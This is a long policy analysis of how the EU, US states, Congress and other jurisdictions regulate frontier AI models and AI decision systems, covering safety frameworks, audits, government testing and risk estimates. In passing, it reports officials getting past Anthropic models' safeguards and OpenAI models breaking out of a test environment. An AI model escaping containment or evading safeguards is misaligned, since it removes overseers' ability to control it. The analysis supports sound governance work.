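The state laws turn a company's own safety policy into a legal obligation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument has considerable merit. If California had written a virus test into a statute in 2024, companies might still be running it long after every new model could pass.

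A vague policy is easier to obey than a precise one. Suppose the San Francisco company's framework promises not to release a model that finds the mistake in more than 70 per cent of failed experiments until an outside laboratory has tested its safeguards. A rival promises to take "appropriate measures" against "significant" biological risks. Both then release models that score 75 per cent, without any outside test. The San Francisco company can be fined for breaking its framework, but the rival probably hasn't broken its own, although its model is just as dangerous. A cautious lawyer would advise both companies to use vague wording in future frameworks.

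A developer can also change its framework, and SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. On a literal reading, the San Francisco company could raise its limit from 70 to 80 per cent on Monday, release the model on Tuesday, and explain the change four weeks later. The change might be hard to hide, because the company would still have to summarise its assessment in the transparency report on Tuesday and could not make misleading statements about its compliance.

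New York's wording may help a little. SB 53 requires a framework describing how the developer "approaches" each topic, while the RAISE Act requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. New York's office can also make rules to implement the act. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53.

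The Code of Practice limits this freedom more by requiring signatories to use measurable tiers and justify them to the AI Office, but signatories still choose the numbers.

### How firm are the published frameworks?

Many developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, assessed the twelve that companies had published in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0 per cent if it didn't mention a criterion, 10 if it barely acknowledged it, 50 if it dealt with it moderately well, and 100 if its treatment was exemplary. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those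 worded as "we will".

The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight, so Anthropic's overall score of 34 per cent is the average of its four group scores. Some of the results were:

| Company | Overall | Finding risks | Analysing and judging risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
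| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

These marks are low partly because the standard is high. Nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as an aspiration. A comparison among the companies is more telling. A framework that copied the best company's answer to each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where such a framework would score 75 per cent and the median is 20. Companies could close much of that gap without new science, for example by appointing a senior executive responsible for risk. The median score for having one was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

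The frameworks are weakest where the state laws rely on them most. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. None committed to a process for finding previously unidentified kinds of risk. Several measured their risk against what competitors had already released. If the San Francisco company did that, it could justify releasing its model on the grounds that a rival's model helped just as much with growing viruses, and the rival could later use the same argument.

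The study has clear limits. It scored documents, so a careful company that writes little could score lower than a careless one that promises a lot. It checked whether a framework contained a capability threshold, but not whether the threshold was low enough to catch a dangerous model. The scores depend on judgement, though several researchers reviewed them and published their reasons. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent.

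Rankings of the companies depend heavily on the evidence used. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Some of the study's scores are also out of date. It used Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The results therefore can't show whether companies have written firmer or vaguer promises since California began to enforce them.

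One of the study's examples suggests why the second outcome is possible. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds on cyber tests, and xAI left them out of the final framework it published that August. SB 53 wasn't yet in force. If it had been, and the thresholds had been in a final framework, xAI could still have removed them, but it would have had to publish a justification.

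## Who checks the assessment, and can a government stop a release?

Companies that build frontier models mostly check their own risk assessments, and no law in Europe or the United States makes them wait for official approval before release. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand a developer's documents and test its model, and the Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn. The US has no comparable statute, and its government tests models only by agreement. But in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend two new models, and critics on the left and the right now say the American system is licensing in practice.

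### From publication to licence

The arrangements differ in how much outsiders can find out and what they can do about it. From weakest to strongest, they are:

| Arrangement | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publication only | The public reads what the developer publishes | California's SB 53 |
| Document requests | Officials demand the developer's records | EU, since August 2026 |
| Outside audit | A hired firm inspects the records | Illinois, from 2028 |
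| Government testing | Officials test the model themselves | US, by agreement; EU, by right |
| Power to block | Officials restrict or withdraw a model | EU, since August 2026 |
| Licence | Nobody may release a model without approval | China, for chatbots offered to the public |

A power to block and a licence differ in what happens when officials do nothing. The San Francisco company whose model gives good advice on growing viruses could release it under a power to block unless an official stepped in, but under a licence it would have to wait for an official to agree. A shortage of staff therefore weakens a power to block and slows releases under a licence.

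### Europe's AI Office

The Commission could not enforce the EU's duties for general-purpose models during their first year. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), published the day the enforcement powers began, described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, officials can ask a developer for documents and other information. If that isn't enough to tell whether the developer is complying, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model or appoint independent experts to do it. Article 93 lets the Commission request measures, which range from better safeguards to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

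If the San Francisco company ran only 30 of its 300 promised virus tests, the AI Office could ask for the records, notice the gap and run the other 270 itself. If the results were alarming, the Commission could ask the company to withdraw the model. But people might have been using it for months by then, because none of these steps has to happen before release. Withdrawal works well for a model that runs on the company's own computers, since the company can switch off access, but it would do little about copies that people had already downloaded.

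The AI Office also has few people to do this work. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, found the "simple request for information" more complicated than that name suggests. The requests showed that officials expected developers to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose models and whether they pose systemic risk. Officials also expected developers to have written the required documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply with its three chapters. Developers whose models pose systemic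 risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55, which covers testing and risk reduction.

Officials can use these questions to establish whether a developer has done the required work, but are less likely to learn whether it did the work well. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. The whistleblower channel may matter most because the unit is so small, and an employee who knows that the company ran 30 tests could save officials months of work.

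### Testing by agreement in the United States

The American testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no legal right to see a model. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, and that many of the other leading developers joined them in May 2026.

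President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 expanded this arrangement. It provides for developers to voluntarily give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. A leaked earlier draft had set the period at 90 days. The order also provides for classified benchmarks, so outsiders can't judge whether the government is measuring the right things.

The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. The legal website Just Security argues that the president could not have created a licence by order anyway, because he would have needed either an existing statute, which the order doesn't cite, or a new one from Congress. It expects courts would quickly block an attempt to impose a licence without a statute.

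The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two months later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not determine which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could cause trouble in Europe, where the AI Office has a legal right to access some of the same models.

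### The models that Washington held back

Ten days after the order, the government stopped a release by other means. Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter ordering it not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to them. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter led Anthropic to suspend access to both.

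Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, says officials had reportedly found ways to get past the models' safeguards. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, says a report from Amazon apparently prompted the decision. The article criticises the government for acting without a formal test or an agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous.

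On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for some US companies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). OpenAI confirmed the same day that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this limited release to pressure from the administration. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on Anthropic's models on 30 June after a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

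The legal basis for the June order to Anthropic was weak. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that a chatbot's answers don't exist until someone asks for them, and that the Commerce Department's export bureau has said this kind of potential access doesn't count as a release. The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its control list, but the category that would have covered them came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

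Anthropic complied within the day, so no court ruled on any of this. A company that faces criminal charges and needs the government's goodwill for its next model has good reason not to challenge a doubtful legal theory in court.

### Does this amount to approval before release?

The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order created a preapproval system that is voluntary in name only, and cites Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The progressive Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion in its own analysis. Their agreement across party lines carries some weight, but the clearest evidence for the conclusion is still the two episodes in June.

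Those episodes don't quite amount to licensing. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public without waiting for permission, and the government intervened three days later. OpenAI's case is much closer to licensing, because the company held back a general release at the government's request. But a licensing system would also normally have a published standard, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal, and outsiders can see none of these in the American arrangement.

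The government has an informal veto, which it may or may not use and whose legal basis is doubtful. For the San Francisco company, the practical effect could be similar to that of a formal veto. Its managers watched Anthropic lose two products in their first week, and they would be unwise to launch a model they know can help people grow viruses before asking the Commerce Department. It is unclear how often the government now refuses a release, because the framework remains secret.

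### Can the testing centre be independent?

CAISI belongs to the department that ordered the June suspension. If CAISI found the San Francisco company's model dangerous, the company's rivals and customers might wonder whether the finding reflected the tests or the company's relations with the White House. Transformer raised this doubt about Anthropic, which already had poor relations with the administration, and found it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a disliked company. The James Madison Institute expects any regulatory choke point to become a political tool eventually, whichever party holds power.

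Pressure could also favour the developer. The Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business, so its officials might hesitate to fail an American model while Chinese competitors are catching up. Publishing the test methods would help with both problems, but the classified benchmarks make that at least partly impossible. The secrecy has a real purpose, because a detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could itself be useful to an attacker.

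The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed release gate, points out that such a gate is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It also questions whether the country needs a new industry of private assessors. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are about five frontier developers to examine.

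### The September accord and its auditors

For now the administration has chosen private auditors. On 29 September Trump published an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The commitments are voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes a description of them as "morally binding" and sees the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

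The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed on some with a White House task force, which were announced on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

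There is no deadline for finishing an audit. If the San Francisco company had signed, it could hire an auditor on 31 December and release its model on 1 January, before the audit had begun. The company would also choose and pay its own auditor. Financial auditing has the same problem, but a financial auditor has thousands of possible clients. An auditor of frontier developers would have only five or six, so losing one would mean losing a large part of the market, which gives the auditor a strong reason to be lenient.

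### What the original FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, addresses the problem of auditor independence in the most detail. It has two levels of outside checking.

Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The requirement would cover some well-funded start-ups that California's revenue threshold leaves out. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

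The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, including for models that only the developer's staff use, and would report at least every six months. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not get it softened first. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any faults, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the plan is adequate.

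Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. For the virus-growing model, the verifier would have to weigh faster vaccine research against a small chance of a deliberate epidemic. The bill lets the verifier choose the method, but the under secretary must approve the verifier's plan.

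Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports this approach, praised the bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases for moving towards a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to lack adequate safeguards, but its accountability to the victims of a catastrophe would be limited. They could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, not for carelessness, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. This protection might be necessary to attract any verifiers, since no small firm could insure itself against liability for an epidemic.

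Under the bill, a developer could release a model before a verifier had reported on it. The developer would have to publish its own risk assessment by launch day, as in California. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but wouldn't need that official's agreement, so a politician would still make the decision.

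### The three bills of December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

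The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require approval before release. SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards before any internal or public use. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read these powers as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

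The table compares the bills on the points most important to a developer with a scheduled release. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from how each bill divides the work.

| | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, revised | SAFE AI | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or verifies | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators | Independent verifiers |
| Who pays | The developer | Probably the developer | Probably the government | Probably the developer |
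| If the work is late | Release can go ahead | Release can probably go ahead | Release probably waits | Release waits |

SAFE AI would largely avoid the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their own examiners. Its evaluators would still answer to the Commerce Department, so the doubts about political pressure on CAISI would apply to them too. SAFE AI would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability the part that would give other obligations consequences, but also the hardest part to turn into a workable standard.

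### When testing runs late

Suppose five developers release four models each in a year, and a thorough test occupies one government team for six weeks. A team that works 48 weeks a year can test eight of the 20 models. Under the June order's 30-day window, even those eight would reach the public before their tests were finished, unless the developers agreed to wait. Under a licence, the other 12 would still be waiting at the end of the year, and the queue would grow by 12 every year. Three teams would be enough to test all 20 models each year.

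A queue of models waiting for licences would put the regulator under pressure to shorten the tests, particularly if a foreign competitor had already released something similar. A power to block models avoids the queue, but the government then has to find the danger before the damage is done. The case for a licence is strongest for models that anyone can download, because the government would have to find the danger in them before release.

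The laws themselves could also be slow to take effect. The July version of FRONTIER starts the verification duty a year after the under secretary first licenses a verifier with capacity to take clients, so if nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. Most of SAFE AI would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, the evaluators would probably not start work until July 2028, although the secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay the bill's biggest problem.

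None of the bills is close to passing. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the original bill after its referral to committee on 23 July. After OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had hoped for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models. Obernolte has not signed on to the revised version, so SAFE AI is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

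Some competing proposals focus on emergency powers to stop a model. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a separate House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Anthropic has circulated a draft that would require officials to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent before they could stop a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That depends on whether the export-control theory of June 2026 would survive in court. If it would not, the government never lawfully had the power it claimed under that theory, and Anthropic's draft would give it a narrow one.

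## How far do the duties agree?

The duties agree more on procedure than on substance. Most of the laws require an organisation to identify risks, estimate them, reduce them and record the work. They differ on which harms count, how much risk is tolerable and the consequences for companies that ignore the rules. Since 2025, duties for frontier models have become more alike, while those for decision systems have mostly diverged.

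The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and a federal draft of June 2026 modelled on them, are bringing American regulation closer to the EU's AI Act. According to the paper, the draft and the Act both define a covered product, require a safety check before sale and make companies report serious incidents.

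This comparison mixes the two kinds of duty by setting an American draft on frontier models beside the EU's rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring. The commentary concedes that general-purpose models don't fit the EU's product-based approach. It is also doubtful that the draft guarantees a check before sale. As the Future of Privacy Forum describes it, outside verifiers would first report within a year of enactment and then every six months, so a company could release a model between reports.

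The table compares the main regimes.

| Regime | Trigger | Duty-holder | Timing | Harms covered | Method prescribed | Publication | Outside check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed use, or safety part of a regulated product | Developer; some deployers | Before sale or first use, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Health, safety, fundamental rights | Fixed steps; developer chooses tests and limits | Database entry for most listed uses | Notified body for some biometrics and products | No sale if the risk is unacceptable; fines |
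| GDPR | High risk from personal data | Organisation using the data | Before processing, since 2018 | Rights and freedoms | Necessity, proportionality, risks, safeguards | Not required | Authority, if high risk remains | Fines |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Developer | Before and after release, since August 2025 | Large-scale harm, including to rights | State-of-the-art tests; details in a voluntary Code | Summary only if needed | AI Office can test | Fines; withdrawal |
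| US state frontier laws | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need $500 million revenue | Developer | By release day, from 2026 or 2027 | Mass casualties or $1 billion damage | Developer's own framework | Framework and summaries | Illinois audit from 2028 | Fines of up to $1 million or $3 million |
| California privacy rules | Six kinds of data processing | Business using the data | Before new processing, since January 2026 | Privacy and other harms to consumers and workers | Weigh benefits against risks | Not required | Agency can demand reports | Fines |
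| Colorado's 2026 law | Technology that materially influences a decision | Deployer and developer | Before use and after a refusal, from January 2027 | Unfair or mistaken decisions | No assessment | Notice of use | None | Lawsuit by attorney general |
| Canada | Federal administrative decision | Department | At design and before launch | Rights, health, economic interests, environment | Scored questionnaire | Full results | Peer review from Level II | Score sets safeguards |
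| China | Public chatbot that could influence opinion | Developer | Before launch | Harmful content, violations of rights, inaccuracy | Question banks with pass marks | Not required | Regulator reviews the filing | No launch without acceptance |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | Significant effect in a listed field | AI business | Since January 2026 | Life, safety, basic rights | Risk plan; impact assessment optional | Assessment not required | Ministry can order changes | Small fine for ignoring an order |
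| South Korea, largest models | 10²⁶ operations and other criteria | Developer | Throughout the model's life | Safety risks | Identify, assess and reduce risks | Not required | Ministry receives results | Small fine for ignoring an order |

The regimes agree best on timing, since nearly all of them expect some work before launch. Only China sets pass marks for the tests.

### A hiring program in four cities

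Suppose that in early 2028 a software firm launches its nurse-ranking program in four cities. Its customers are a public hospital in Berlin, a for-profit hospital company in Los Angeles, and hospitals in Denver and Seoul. They would owe roughly these documents:

- In Berlin, the firm owes a risk management file, technical documentation, instructions for use and a declaration of conformity. The hospital owes a fundamental rights impact assessment and a data protection impact assessment.
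- In Denver, the firm gives the hospital documents on the program's uses, training data, limitations and risks, with instructions for monitoring and human review. The hospital owes applicants a notice and owes rejected nurses an explanation. Neither owes an assessment.
- In Los Angeles, the hospital company owes a risk assessment, a certified filing and notices to applicants. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) finds no duty on developers in California's rules comparable to the one in Colorado.
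- In Seoul, the firm owes plans for managing risks and protecting users, an explanation of how the program reaches its results, and records of its safety work. The hospital probably counts as a user and owes none of these.

The firm could write one description of the program, its training data and its known faults, and use it in all four cities. The Berlin file needs the most detail, so it would make sense to write that first and shorten it for the others.

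The test results are harder to reuse. Suppose the Denver hospital matches the earlier example, in which the program wrongly rejects 1 per cent of applicants. In Seoul, suppose one applicant in five has a career gap, the program wrongly puts half of those applicants at the bottom of the list, and recruiters correct only half of those errors. The share of applicants wrongly rejected is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. The firm's test measures only the second of these three numbers, and even that may change when the program reads Korean applications instead of English ones.

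The recruiters' role also affects which law applies. DLA Piper points out that Colorado's law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, while California's rules on automated decisions cover technology that substantially replaces human judgement. If recruiters in Los Angeles reread every file and make the decision themselves, the program may not trigger an assessment on that ground, while the Denver hospital would still have to comply. California's rule encourages companies to keep human review, which is a useful safeguard, but it may also excuse them from the assessment that would show whether the recruiters save any applicants the program would have rejected.

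### A frontier model released worldwide

The San Francisco company with the virus-growing model has an easier task. Assume that it has over $500 million in revenue, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and releases the model in 2027. It would owe:

- in the EU, a notice that the model has passed the compute threshold, a safety framework, a model report and reports of serious incidents. Signatories give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, according to Kyrychenko and colleagues
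- in California, New York and Illinois, a published framework, a transparency report, regular summaries about internal use and incident reports, plus registration in New York and Illinois and a yearly audit in Illinois from 2028
- in South Korea, the results of its risk work, if the model meets the other criteria in the decree
- in China, a security assessment and an algorithm filing, if it offers a chatbot to the public there

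Much of this material overlaps. Three of the four risks the Code names (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) closely match the three ways a model can cause a catastrophe under California's SB 53. The company could therefore run its virus tests once, put the full results in the European report and publish a summary in the United States. A framework detailed enough for New York would probably satisfy California too.

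Incident reports could follow the same approach. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the usual deadline as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, so it would make sense for a company to report within 72 hours everywhere in the United States. The virus tests would help little with the Chinese filing, which depends on how the chatbot answers questions about politics, discrimination and other subjects.

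These assessments are easier to reuse partly because they concentrate on what the model can do. For example, a model's ability to work out why a virus culture failed is much the same in the EU and California. The risk from a hiring program depends far more on local applicants and recruiters.

### Technical standards

Companies that sell in several countries often turn to international standards. ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system for AI, with policies, responsibilities and regular reviews, and an outside body can certify that a company's system meets the standard. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42005 covers how to assess a system's possible effects on people and society. NIST's voluntary framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A firm that followed these documents would already have many of the procedures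 and records that the laws require.

A firm certified under ISO/IEC 42001 would not necessarily have looked for the risks that the AI Act covers. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, finds that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects individuals. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. A certified firm could therefore still sell a program that marks down nurses with career gaps.

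The EU has asked its own standards bodies for replacements. If a company follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the company meets the requirements the standard covers unless the authorities prove otherwise. According to the Joint Research Centre, a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot create this presumption.

One European standard has this status so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard, which covers quality management systems, in July. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. An annex in the draft, listed in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 should be able to keep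 some of its procedures.

The standard that matters most for risk assessment, prEN 18228, is still a draft. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the German public could comment on it until 11 November. The updated timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the other harmonised standards were also unfinished on 21 October 2026. On 27 November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) added a complaint about how openly the standards are being developed.

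Even a finished standard would leave the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, to the developer. The draft text, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two firms could both follow the standard even if one tolerated a two-point gap between men and women and the other a five-point gap. The difference would at least be easier to spot because their files would look alike.

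The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models by October, so frontier developers have none to wait for. The Code of Practice does not create the same legal presumption as a standard would.

### Borrowed laws and borrowed frameworks

Legislators also copy one another. New York took most of its text from California, Illinois used similar definitions, and the federal draft follows the same pattern. South Korea's categories resemble the EU's, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) describes the Korean scheme as simpler, with most duties attached to high-impact AI. A lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI* groups the EU, Brazil and South Korea together because all three match duties to the severity of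 possible harm.

The resemblance between these duties is fairly loose. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* finds that the EU, the United States and China all sort AI by risk, but China requires an assessment when a chatbot can influence public opinion, while California's privacy rules base theirs on the use of personal data.

Frontier laws also share an origin in the safety frameworks that companies wrote before any law required them. A few companies wrote these frameworks, often with access to one another's versions, so laws based on them will tend to be similar. Agreement among the laws is therefore weak evidence that the approach is right. SaferAI's review found the frameworks weakest on how much risk to tolerate, and the laws also leave that choice to the developer.

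### Differences over harm, and the retreat since 2025

Even closely related laws can treat the same event differently. Suppose a model runs a campaign of false stories that changes the result of a national election. The developer should have examined that possibility as harmful manipulation under the Code, but the campaign would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53 unless it also caused casualties or property damage above the law's thresholds.

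Politics has widened the gap for decision systems. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that could cost states federal funds if their AI laws conflicted with national policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with narrowing or rolling back laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. That probably overstates its effect in Colorado, where businesses had fought the 2024 act from the start and xAI had sued to block it. New York and Illinois still completed their frontier laws despite the order.

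The EU retreated less than Colorado, whose legislators removed the impact assessment altogether. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the AI Act too demanding and calls the July changes more cosmetic than real, because they mainly gave the EU more time. If Raposo is right, a Berlin hospital will face much the same duties as before, only later.

California is the main exception to the retreat. Risk Management Magazine's *What Risk Managers Need to Know About the EU AI Act* (2026) describes California as the closest American equivalent of the EU model. Vietnam has also added assessments for high-risk systems. The trend for decision systems is therefore mixed, and jurisdictions differ more than they did when Colorado passed its first act.

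The trend for frontier models is clearer but rests on few cases. The EU, California and South Korea have put duties into force since August 2025, New York and Illinois will follow in January, and none of the five has repealed its duties. But New York and Illinois largely copied California, so the five reflect about three separate decisions. California and New York also reached agreement partly by dropping stricter provisions. The two families probably differ partly because frontier laws affect a handful of companies that already had frameworks, while a hiring law affects thousands of employers that had nothing similar.

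Congress could still change this. The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. That would have replaced three similar state laws with one federal law, but it could have removed Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place.

### Common rules or variety

One argument for common rules is the cost of complying with different ones. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that large companies can afford a separate compliance team for each jurisdiction, while mid-sized firms must either stay out of some markets or risk breaking the rules. Kyrychenko and colleagues add that a single AI decision can violate several laws at once and be penalised under each. Common rules would also let officials compare results. If officials in Berlin and Seoul measured the career-gap effect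 in the same way, hospitals in one city could learn from a bad result in the other.

The argument for varied rules is that nobody yet knows which ones work. The University of Turku attributes divergence to each jurisdiction's circumstances, but some of it also serves as an experiment. From 2027, Colorado will rely on explanations and appeals, while California will combine assessments with individual rights. Researchers will be able to compare the two approaches, which they could not have done if every state had copied Colorado's first act.

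Differences between the laws can also limit the damage when several share a mistake. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model as dangerous as the San Francisco company's, the model would fall just below the thresholds in the three American states and South Korea, but it would still exceed the EU's lower threshold.

The argument for common rules is therefore strongest for test methods and reporting formats, where differences add work without protecting anyone. It is weaker for compute thresholds and limits on acceptable risk. Regulators in Berlin and Seoul could use the same test to check whether a hiring system wrongly rejects nurses with career gaps, and still disagree about how many wrongful rejections to allow.

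## Can the risk be expressed as a number?

Anyone can put a number on an AI risk, but the evidence for that number varies greatly. An assessor can take most of the figures for a hiring program from past applications, but there are no past cases to count for a catastrophe involving a frontier model. Researchers therefore divide the path to such a catastrophe into steps, measure the steps they can, and ask experts about the rest. In the estimates they published in 2025 and 2026, the highest plausible value is often about a hundred times the lowest.

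### Expected harm

The usual figure is expected harm, which is the likelihood of each outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all outcomes. Suppose the San Francisco company's virus-growing model creates a one-in-ten chance each year of a laboratory accident that kills five people, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic that kills two million. The expected harm is 0.1 × 5 + 0.001 × 2,000,000, or 2,000.5 deaths a year. Almost all of it comes from the epidemic, so a small error in the epidemic's probability can change the total more than a large error in the accident's.

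The calculation needs a complete list of outcomes, a probability for each, and a common scale of harm. Leaving an outcome off the list has the same effect as assigning it a probability of zero. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that many current estimates may be lower bounds because they omit possible outcomes. A lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe.

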